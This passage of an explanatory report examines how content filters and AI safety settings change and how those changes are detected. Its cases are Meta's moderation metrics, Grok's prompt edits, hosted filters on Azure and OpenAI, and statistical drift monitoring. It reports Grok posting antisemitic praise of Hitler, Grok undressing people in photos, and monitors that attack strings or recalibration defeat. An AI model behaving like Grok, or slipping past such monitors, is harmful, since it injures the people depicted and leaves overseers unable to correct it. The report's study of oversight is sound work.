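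Over 18 months, the measured share roughly tripled. The second quarter of 2025 most strongly suggests that filter settings had a substantial effect, because Meta attributed that quarter's increase to its own efforts to reduce mistakes and said it had taken measures to limit the increase. The fall of about a fifth at the end of 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection systems, also suggests such an effect.

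The third quarter is much harder to interpret because Meta had changed how it trained the people who label the samples, which can raise measured prevalence even if users see the same posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier increase in measured violent content to better labelling and said the amount on the platform had not risen. Social Media Today wrote that the new method in 2025 made it hard to tell whether that year's increase was significant. Meta could have resolved much of this uncertainty by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from before the change, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest when a definition changes.

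Other changes were smaller. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. It rose again in the third quarter, when the labelling changed. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, again supposedly because of labelling. On Facebook the same category fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Violent content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%, and Meta again cited real-world events.

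### What prevalence misses

When Meta allowed some statements about immigration and gender that it had banned, views of those statements stopped counting as violations. A steady figure for hateful conduct after January 2025 is therefore weak evidence that users' experience stayed the same. To check whether it did, Meta would have to label new samples under the old policy as well.

The labeller may also make the same mistakes as the filter. In March 2026 Meta said that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If the same model, or a closely related one, both enforces a policy and labels the sample, a harmful post that it misclassifies stays up and isn't counted. Pinterest avoids the most direct form of this problem by not using its labelling model for enforcement. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether it does the same.

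Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. Estimating a prevalence of 0.065% to within 0.005 percentage points, the precision implied by a range of 0.06–0.07%, would take a simple random sample of about a million labelled views. Sampling more heavily where violations are likely reduces that number. For the rarest violations, Meta gives only an upper limit; its example is 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. It warns that these limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point without any real change. That is nearly as much as the whole limit, so the measure is least informative about some of the most serious violations.

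A global average can also hide a large local change. Meta reported a reduction in US mistakes alongside prevalence figures for the whole world. According to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, 95% of Meta's users are outside the United States. If the US accounted for 5% of views and the prevalence of bullying there doubled from 0.065% to 0.13%, the global figure would rise only to 0.068%, still within the published range of 0.06–0.07%. The global figure would likewise hide a sharp increase in a small country at war. Outside advisers had asked for regional figures years earlier, according to Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Meta responded to their recommendations together, saying that it already planned some of them and considered a few infeasible.

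Counting views can also understate harms aimed at particular people. It treats harm as proportional to views, so a humiliating post seen by twelve classmates barely registers. The measure also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. According to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the bullying figure includes only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. Yet bullying is one of the areas where Meta relied more on user reports after the 2025 change. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that such reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on individual judgement and people use the reporting tools inconsistently.

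### The Oversight Board's objection

The Oversight Board is an independent body that rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions and makes non-binding recommendations. In April 2025 it published decisions in 11 cases, its first to comment on the January changes. It objected that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not said publicly what human rights assessment, if any, it had done beforehand. The Board asked Meta to examine whether reducing automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries with recent crises or armed conflicts.

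The Board disagreed with Meta mainly over procedure and was not simply asking for more removals. A majority upheld Meta's decision to leave up two provocative videos about transgender people, and the Board criticised the wrongful removal of a drag artist's video, noting that such mistakes can cost people income. It also criticised Meta for acting too slowly during the 2024 UK riots, when Meta took crisis measures only after three posts advocating violence had appeared. Requiring a long assessment before every change would have delayed those measures further.

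Meta faced no comparable emergency in January 2025. Wrongful removals were doing harm every day, which was a reason not to delay for long. But Meta could have raised its thresholds in one policy area or group of countries at a time and compared the results with those from areas or countries where nothing had changed. It could also have introduced the new thresholds separately from the new rules on hateful conduct. Either step would have made the later figures much easier to interpret.

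Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) listed the Board's recommendation on risks to LGBTQIA+ people as "Assessing Feasibility". In its human rights report for 2025, Meta says it discussed the effects of the January changes with outside groups. But the report still relies on a 2022 risk assessment that predates those changes, and Meta presents the higher confidence requirement as a way to reduce the risk to free expression.

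### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, some of this assessment is a legal duty. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which is separate from the EU AI Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights. Platforms must also do an assessment before deploying functionalities likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Each assessment has to consider how the platform's content moderation systems influence the risks.

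The rule on prior assessment would clearly cover a new product feature with a critical impact. A higher threshold on an existing filter is a harder case, because a company could argue that it has not deployed anything. The yearly assessment would still have to consider the new threshold, but possibly months after it took effect.

Article 15 requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by EU language, which helps expose differences that a global average would hide. But "accuracy" can mean several things. If it means the share of all decisions that are correct, the filter in the million-conversation example was 99.49% accurate before the operator raised the threshold and 99.84% accurate afterwards, even though it then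 missed six times as much harm. With no filter, the figure after the change would have been 99.85%. Only a requirement to report the catch rate as well would expose the problem.

Meta also cited the Act's timetable when it moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026. The new reports still give figures by quarter, but outsiders may have to wait longer to see the effect of a change.

### The ranking fault of 2021 to 2022

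A few years earlier, part of Facebook's filtering had been weakened by accident. Facebook demotes some posts it considers harmful or suspect instead of deleting them, so that fewer people see them. These include posts that come close to breaking its rules and posts that its classifiers have flagged but nobody has reviewed yet. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), based on an internal company report, describes how this demotion system failed.

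In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Views of posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged were rising by as much as 30% when they should have been falling. The system was also failing to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential risks of this kind, which doesn't mean half of the posts were harmful.

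The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the autumn of 2021, so a search through recent changes might not have found it. Meta confirmed that it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, each coinciding with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. It said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect content that met the threshold for deletion.

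That last point helps explain why the fault was hard to see from outside. Deletions continued as normal, and a post that wrongly kept its views looks like any other popular post. Prevalence sampling would have caught some of the nudity and violence, but not borderline posts, because a reviewer would correctly label them as allowed. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) recounted that the public learned of the fault only when The Verge published its article.

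Meta's engineers noticed the consequences of the failure before they knew that demotion had stopped working. They could have checked demotion more directly by comparing the views of a random group of posts marked for demotion with those of similar posts left alone. Roughly equal views would have meant that demotion was not working, whether the cause was a new setting or a bug from 2019. Because this fault came and went, Facebook would have had to run the comparison continuously.

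## Grok: instructions and image limits changed without effective review

Faults in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, usually become public within hours because Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X, whereas the public took months to learn that Facebook's demotion system had failed. In 2025, three changes to Grok's instructions caused public outcry. After the second, xAI promised controls that should have made the third much less likely. In January 2026, X had to restrict Grok's image editing because people were using it to undress strangers in photographs.

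### How a system prompt filters

A system prompt is standing text that an operator gives a language model before each conversation. Most of it is usually about the model's task and tone, but a single line can act as a content filter. An operator who wants a chatbot to avoid certain sources can build a classifier that removes them from search results, or have one person spend about a minute writing an instruction to ignore them. Another line can loosen a filter, for example by telling the model that it is fine to give offence.

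Filtering by prompt is harder to measure than filtering by classifier because it involves no score, threshold or alert. When the model leaves something out as instructed, the logged answer looks ordinary. To find out what effect a line in the prompt has, the operator has to send the same questions with and without it, more than once each, because a model may follow an instruction only some of the time.

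### February 2025: one employee, no confirmation

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok 3's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of it. When other users asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, the reasoning it displays before answering mentioned the instruction. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once, but by the morning of February 23 Grok was naming Trump in its answer again. It is unclear how long the instruction had been live before anyone noticed.

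Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). He said xAI reversed it once users pointed it out, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone inside the company noticed sooner. He also said the employee came from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. That may be true, but it matters more that one person could change what the chatbot told everyone about the company's owner.

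In a post that he later deleted, Babuschkin said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was telling Grok to do. But The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin called this a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident. In effect, xAI was relying on users to review a document that they had to extract from the chatbot.

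### May 2025: a review that someone could avoid

xAI said that someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. For several hours that day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the bot kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. The company said it had investigated and reversed the change, and that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not identify the person or publish the added text.

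The missing text mattered almost immediately, because Grok had also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible. The company later blamed the unauthorised change for those comments too. Outsiders could have judged whether that was plausible if they had known the exact wording and when the change was reversed.

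xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and keep a history of every revision. It also promised checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and round-the-clock monitoring to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. Among the first instructions it published, Newsday found one that described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

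### July 2025: old instructions return

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI edited Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, a software update restored a set of discarded instructions, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was in code "upstream" of the bot, which handles material before it reaches the model. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler publicly on X. xAI says the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. It then removed the old code and restructured the system.

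To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour went away. In a technical account quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would and keep the exchange engaging. When the post was extremist, these lines pushed the reply towards extremism too.

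Outsiders could see the posts and the weekend edit, but only xAI has reported when the upstream change happened, how long it lasted and what caused it. In a statement reposted in *groks instructies*, the company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Yet on July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted by Maginative. Both statements could be true if the model had learned extremist material and the old instructions made it more likely to reproduce that material. The weekend edit is not among the passages xAI blamed, although it encouraged similar behavior. As with Meta's simultaneous changes in January 2025, nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

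### What became of xAI's promises

xAI said in July that it evaluates changes to the bot before releasing them. The upstream update must have either escaped those tests or passed them. This was a different failure from May's, since xAI did not claim that anyone had evaded a review. But a review that covers only edits to the prompt is inadequate if other code can also put instructions in front of the model.

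The old instructions stayed live for 16 hours, overnight and into the next afternoon, which casts doubt on whether xAI had the round-the-clock monitoring it had promised less than two months earlier. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping even one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. But the monitors may have belonged to another team, so the safety team's size doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise.

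Publishing the prompts worked better, at least for a while. GitHub shows which words changed and when, so the prompts had a public change log, though it lacked the test results that a full change record would include. This let Czopek quote the July 4 edit. Later that month, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) followed xAI's attempts to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own and from saying that its surname was Hitler. He could read the new instructions in full, including the words "even when asked", which xAI later added to one of them.

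But the log was incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the history of the published prompts lacked the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI had blamed for the July failure. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live, which would prevent delays and oversights but would still miss text that other software inserts.

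Outsiders can sometimes show that a published prompt differs from the live one, but showing that they match is much harder. Users can ask Grok to print its instructions, but they can't be sure that the text it prints is the live prompt. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt, Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate. He then found signs that it might be a display fault, and later noted that the text some users obtained might have come from a search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

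The published files are also templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, so software can fill in parts of them when a conversation starts. Another test would be to send the published prompt to the same model through xAI's developer service and compare the answers with the live bot's. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists extra text that xAI injects at the start of requests to that service, which might itself make the answers differ. Reliably confirming that the live bot uses the published prompt would probably require an auditor with access to the running system.

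xAI also seems to have stopped updating the log. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited it with regular releases, at a time when six of the eight developers it compared showed users nothing of the system prompts for their leading models. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse, which tracks GitHub projects, showed no change to xAI's files for about six months. In April Willison (2026) had called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. If the tracker is right, the public log has no entry for January 2026, when the limits on Grok's images changed.

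### The image limits of January 2026

In late 2025, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, including by removing their clothes. AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1. Over half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The group used Google's Gemini model to judge ages. If Gemini wrongly labelled 1% of adults as 18 or younger, about half of the 2% would be mistakes. According to Vergnolle, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

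The restrictions came piecemeal. An early one removed the media tab from Grok's account (Gamereactor, *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*). This presumably made the images harder to browse but would not have stopped anyone from making them. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 15, Ofcom (2026) noted that X "has said it has implemented measures" to prevent people from using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept the investigation open.

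Reuters found that Grok continued to generate sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). A test like this can show that a filter fails, but not how often. To estimate the catch rate, X would have needed to run a fixed test set before and after each restriction. It would have needed to test the Grok account on X and the standalone chatbot separately, because the measures Ofcom described in January concerned the account. In October 2026 Ofcom reported new limits on the standalone chatbot, including one to stop UK users from generating or sharing pornographic content. By then xAI had become SpaceXAI.

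In January the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. The order extended one from 2025 about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Newsbeast's *Ξεκινά επίσημη έρευνα για τις εικόνες σεξουαλικού χαρακτήρα που αναρτήθηκαν στο X* reports a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission doubted X's compliance and needed to be able to see the documents on request. Such an order can preserve a record of changes only if someone wrote one. On December 3, four weeks before the order was due to expire, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's investigation.

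Ofcom had also reached no findings by October 14, when it narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes another filter failure, unrelated to the Grok reports, that Ofcom found in evidence gathered under its formal powers. Age-restricted pornography on X remained visible to accounts whose owners had not proved that they were adults, but only under certain conditions, so outsiders would have struggled to find the fault. X fixed it after Ofcom raised it.

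Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk assessment reports X had produced under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged that its controls were managing it. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Otherwise, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by leaving it out of its reports.

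### Which controls could have stopped which change

Separation of duties, which U.S. Bank lacked, means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. For a system prompt, one person would write the change, another would approve it, and the deployment software would reject any change without that approval. This would probably have stopped the February instruction, which Babuschkin said was obviously not in line with xAI's values. In May xAI already had a review process but lacked enforcement, which requires that people who write prompts be unable to edit the live system directly.

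A company can also regularly compare its running settings with the approved ones, much as hospitals audit the alarm limits on their monitors. For a prompt, software can compute a short code from the approved text and another from the live text. If the texts differ by even one word, the codes will almost certainly differ, and the system can raise an alarm or restore the approved version. This check could have caught the May change within minutes, if whoever made the change could not also alter the approved copy.

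The July problem would have been harder to catch because the old instructions came from upstream code, so a check of the prompt file alone might have found nothing wrong. The comparison would have to cover the complete text that reaches the model, except for parts that are supposed to vary, such as the date and the user's post. A second reviewer might also have missed the problem unless the proposed update included an example of that complete text.

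Both controls are weak against a change that the company's leadership wants. The July 4 edit was public, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI considered it unauthorised. If Musk was adjusting the prompt himself, as his July 12 post suggests, anyone asked to approve his changes would have been his employee. The image scandal may not have involved an unauthorised change either. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for speed, edginess and market value. If xAI never approved a limit on undressing people in photographs, the running settings may have matched the approved ones throughout. In that case, only testing before release, or the risk assessment had it covered Grok, would have revealed the problem.

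## Hosted content filters that change beneath their customers

Many companies that build products on another company's model also use the content filter that comes with it. The filter's classifier runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can replace it without changing anything the customer controls. The customer can then compare its running settings with the approved ones, a check that might have caught xAI's May change within minutes, and find nothing wrong even though the filter behaves differently from the week before.

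### A prompt on Azure, July and August 2025

Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, described an apparent change to the content filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models. One of the products he supported used GPT-4 to turn incident reports into structured data. In July the filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time on suspicion of self-harm, which he attributed to the descriptions of injuries in the reports. When he returned to the problem a couple of weeks later, in August, the prompt passed consistently, although he had not changed the prompt, the model or the filter settings.

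Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the filter still blocked 60% of attempts, five in a row would pass about 1% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 10,000. The cause is less clear. Azure can filter the model's output as well as the user's input, and a language model often words its answer differently each time, so the July blocks may have depended on how each answer described the injuries. If so, either a slight change in the model's wording or a new classifier could have ended the blocking. Donoher suspected the filter. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in the meantime, and he wondered whether Microsoft had also updated the language model behind its filter.

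He asked on Microsoft's support forum for a timeline of filter updates to compare with his own results. Amira Bedhiafi, a volunteer moderator, replied that there was no public changelog. According to Bedhiafi, Microsoft does not always announce updates to its safety systems, and it can tune the classifiers without changing the API version. A customer whose software always requests the same API version could therefore still receive a new classifier. Bedhiafi does not speak for Microsoft, but nobody from the company corrected the answer in the thread.

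A developer at LG Electronics raised a similar problem in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026). Azure had blocked two Korean prompts as high-severity violence but later let them through with a low-severity warning. One asked for the latest IT news and the other for news about Yemen. LG had not changed its filter settings, and the developer wanted to know whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. A Microsoft support moderator supplied settings that blocked the "sensitive prompts". If these were the same two prompts, the new settings again blocked a request for IT news. The customer accepted the case as resolved, but the published summary does not show whether the classifier had changed.

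### What a customer's own records can cover

A customer can log every setting it controls. On Azure these include the filter configuration attached to a deployed model. Bedhiafi noted that since February 2025 customers have also been able to choose a configuration for each request in a request header. This lets them try a stricter or looser filter on a small part of the traffic before adopting it. But a programmer can also use the header to switch filters from inside the application, and a change record that covers only the cloud account's settings would not show the switch.

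Customers of OpenAI's moderation service set their own thresholds, but OpenAI controls the classifier that produces the scores. Those scores give earlier warning of a change than the severity levels LG was watching. If an upgrade lowers a text's score from 0.9 to 0.6, a developer with a threshold of 0.5 can see the shift before any verdict changes, while a customer who sees only severity levels will notice nothing until the text moves to a different level.

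Providers have reasons not to let customers keep an old classifier indefinitely. When someone publishes a phrasing that defeats the filter, the provider may need to fix it within hours, and any customer on the old version would remain exposed. A detailed changelog could also show attackers where a filter had become more lenient. But a provider could include a filter version number in every response without either risk. That number would have let Donoher check whether the filter changed between July and August, even if Microsoft never explained how.

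### GPT-5.3-Codex and the older model

OpenAI already reports a comparable detail, the name of the model that produced each response. In February 2026, some customers used that name to discover that they were not getting the model they had chosen.

GPT-5.3-Codex was a model for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on February 5, 2026, called it the company's most capable model so far for cybersecurity work. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the resulting safeguards, in which classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic also uses this technique, called a fallback. OpenAI warned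 that legitimate security work, and sometimes unrelated work, might trigger this fallback.

A customer's software can easily count refusals that return an error, but a fallback to another model returns an ordinary answer, perhaps a slightly worse one, and leaves the error count unchanged. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying user reported that Codex suddenly became much slower on the afternoon of February 12 and felt different to work with. The user turned on detailed logging and found a completed response with the model listed as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". In a later comment, apparently the same person said that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

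The slowdown alone would have been weak evidence. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user estimated that the new model was itself about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex. Another participant suspected OpenAI of testing different models on its customers. Without being notified or checking the logs, users could not tell whether a safety check, an experiment or an overloaded server was causing the delay.

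A participant in a related discussion attributed the episode to a bug that had wrongly flagged some users and said OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That was a forecast for the safeguards as a whole, not a count of the people the fault affected, and a small portion of traffic could still mean serious disruption for a few customers. At the time, OpenAI was checking whole accounts and planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. Under an account-level check, a user whom a classifier flags by mistake can lose the better model for all their work, including work unrelated to security.

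OpenAI first added a rerouting notice to an early test version of Codex's command-line program, and said that all other versions of Codex would support one within days. It also told customers that API request logs would show which model had responded. These notices would have been more useful on the day the fallback started. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, so a person flagged by mistake might have had to do this to get back a model they were paying for. Companies could apply on behalf of a whole team. According to *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, ChatGPT subscribers can no longer use either model in Codex. Someone replying there to an annoyed customer conceded that OpenAI should have given more notice.

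A customer can automate the Hacker News user's check by comparing the model it requested with the one named in each response. This takes almost no effort and would have revealed the rerouting at the first affected request. The customer has to keep its list of acceptable names up to date. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers later models, warns that the specific model behind a general name can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved. The check also would not detect a change to a filter if the same model kept answering.

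### Sending the same 500 prompts each week

A customer can detect a change in a hosted filter by sending it the same set of prompts every week. For example, the filter might block 310 of 500 prompts one week and 275 the next.

| | Blocked in week 2 | Passed in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in week 1 | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| Passed in week 1 | 5 | 185 | 190 |
| Total | 275 | 225 | 500 |

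If the filter is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same verdict on the same text, a single changed verdict is enough to show that it has changed. Statistics are useful when the filter has some randomness, or when the test also passes through a model whose answers vary.

A system with some randomness will change a few verdicts even if nobody has altered it. A prompt that it blocks 60% of the time, like Donoher's, has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of going from blocked to passed between one week and the next. It has the same 24% chance of going from passed to blocked. The two chances are equal whatever the blocking rate, so random changes should divide roughly evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far the actual changes depart from an even split. With *b* for the prompts that went from blocked to passed and *c* for those that went the other way, the statistic is

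$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-5)^2}{40+5} \approx 27.2$$

For an unchanged system, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 5 would occur by chance about once in 13 million comparisons, so the customer can be confident that something changed.

The test requires a saved verdict for every prompt. A customer who kept only the weekly totals would have to treat 310 and 275 as results from two unrelated groups of 500. The statistic would then be about 5.0, which chance alone would produce about one week in 40. That is suggestive, but most people would want to see another week's results before complaining to the provider.

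McNemar's statistic would be zero if 22 prompts had moved in each direction, even though 44 verdicts had changed. To detect such changes, the customer can compare the total with the number of verdicts that change when the whole set is run twice on the same day without an update. The test also assumes that the prompts change independently. Forty rewordings of one question would probably all flip together, making the result look far stronger than it was. A customer who tests every week and investigates each result beyond the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. At the 0.1% level, false alarms would come about once in 19 years, and 11 changes in one direction with none in the other would still trigger an investigation.

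To tell whether the filter had got better or worse, the LG developer also needs to know which prompts are harmful. If 300 of the 500 prompts are harmful and 200 are harmless, the same 40 and 5 changed verdicts could produce either of these results.

| | Week 1 | Week 2, better filter | Week 2, worse filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 260 of 300 | 265 of 300 | 220 of 300 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 50 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 55 of 200 |
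| Catch rate | 87% | 88% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 5% | 28% |
| Total blocked | 310 | 275 | 275 |

Someone therefore has to label the test prompts in advance. Any sensible labeller would mark a request for IT news as harmless, so the change LG noticed was an improvement at least for that prompt. Two prompts are far too few to show whether the filter had also started to miss real threats.

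The set should include plenty of borderline prompts, because a modest update to the filter won't change its verdict on prompts it classifies with near certainty. The catch rate on such a set will usually be lower than on ordinary traffic, so the customer should use that rate only to track changes over time. The set will also lack any attacks invented after the customer assembled it. The customer can put new prompts in a second set, which keeps the original comparison intact.

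Regularly sending harmful prompts to test a filter can look like misuse. OpenAI may suspend access to its cyber models when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. A customer testing a filter for cyber misuse would do well to arrange the test with the provider first.

### Statistical detection in live traffic

Statistical monitoring of live traffic doesn't require choosing prompts. Two papers from 2026 measured how well it works on safety classifiers. Both kept the classifier fixed and changed the traffic, so neither directly tested the problem Donoher may have had.

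The shift detector that Leong tested measures the gap between recent and reference scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \sup_x \left| \hat{F}_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat{F}_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

Here *F̂*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*, and *D* is the largest gap between the reference and recent shares at any score. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of recent scores are, *D* is at least 0.3. Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the alarm so that only about 3% of those streams would have triggered it.

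The detection rate of about 87% came from 800 runs, with 20 random repetitions of each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes. Each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, mostly harmful. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The delay varied by classifier. When the new prompts were harmful requests in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, the alarm took an average of 32 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 94 with Llama Guard 3.

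Leong cautions that these results measure how well the system detects an abrupt, artificial change in scores and do not show that it can recognise falling accuracy. One of the five kinds of change was supposed to hide harmful passages in long texts, but the software cut every text off after 1,000 characters. In two-thirds of the examples the classifier received only the harmless part, so an alarm on those runs was a response to an unfamiliar style of writing.

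Real harm is usually too rare to show up this way. In the million-conversation service, harmful conversations rose from 0.1% to 0.15% of the total. Even if the classifier gave completely different scores to harmful and harmless conversations, that increase could widen the gap *D* by at most 0.0005. An operator would need about 15 million conversations in each of the two groups, or about a month of traffic in total, to distinguish a gap that small from chance at the 5% level. Replacing the classifier, by contrast, could change the scores of nearly every harmless conversation and might be obvious within an hour.

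When live scores shift, a customer can usually use the fixed test set to tell whether its users or the filter changed. The filter has changed if scores on the fixed prompts shift too; otherwise the cause is probably a change in traffic. This is a good reason to run the two methods together, even though the live monitor is poor at finding rare harm.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to estimate errors more directly. They trained small statistical models, called probes, to estimate from a classifier's internal signals how likely each verdict was to conflict with a company's written policy. One probe covered "safe" verdicts, where an error means missed harm, and the other covered "unsafe" verdicts, where an error means something harmless was blocked. Their monitor raises an alarm when the estimated rate of either kind of error rises persistently.

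In their test with Llama Guard 3, traffic began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000 items, the share from a new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30%. The researchers tested ten categories ten times each, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from that category would have arrived. A sudden campaign on a small service might look like this, but most harms would never approach such a share.

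The probes were not clearly better at raising the alarm than a simple score comparison like Leong's, which also caught all 100 campaigns. The score comparison caught them slightly later, at a typical share of 13.4%, but gave no false alarms in 90 clean runs, whereas the probes gave 14. The probes' main advantage was in correcting verdicts. On one dataset they caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard had passed, but also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%.

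In another experiment, the researchers responded to an alarm by updating the probes with newly labelled examples, adding the attack to the reference traffic and recalibrating the monitor. They then introduced another kind of attack. Two campaigns that came fourth and fifth in such a series raised no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so many earlier attacks. Recalibrating a monitor on recent traffic can make it accept whatever has been getting through, so an operator should keep the original reference set and compare against it occasionally.

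Sandoval and Topcu simulated all the changes in traffic, used only single exchanges in English and relied mainly on a language model to judge which verdicts were wrong. Their probes also need access to the classifier's internal signals, whereas a customer of a hosted filter gets at most a score. In their tests, probes that used only the score caught far fewer of the missed unsafe items, because the classifier had confidently labelled many of those items "safe".

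Such a customer can instead run its own classifier beside the hosted filter and track how often the two disagree. When Leong tested this against attacks, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 prompts with attack strings that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier. Leong did not test whether the comparison also reveals changes to a hosted filter, but it should, because the customer controls when its own classifier changes. The comparison is much less useful when both classifiers already consider the content harmful, and in that case disagreement revealed only one attack in 50.

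### Customers who want nothing kept

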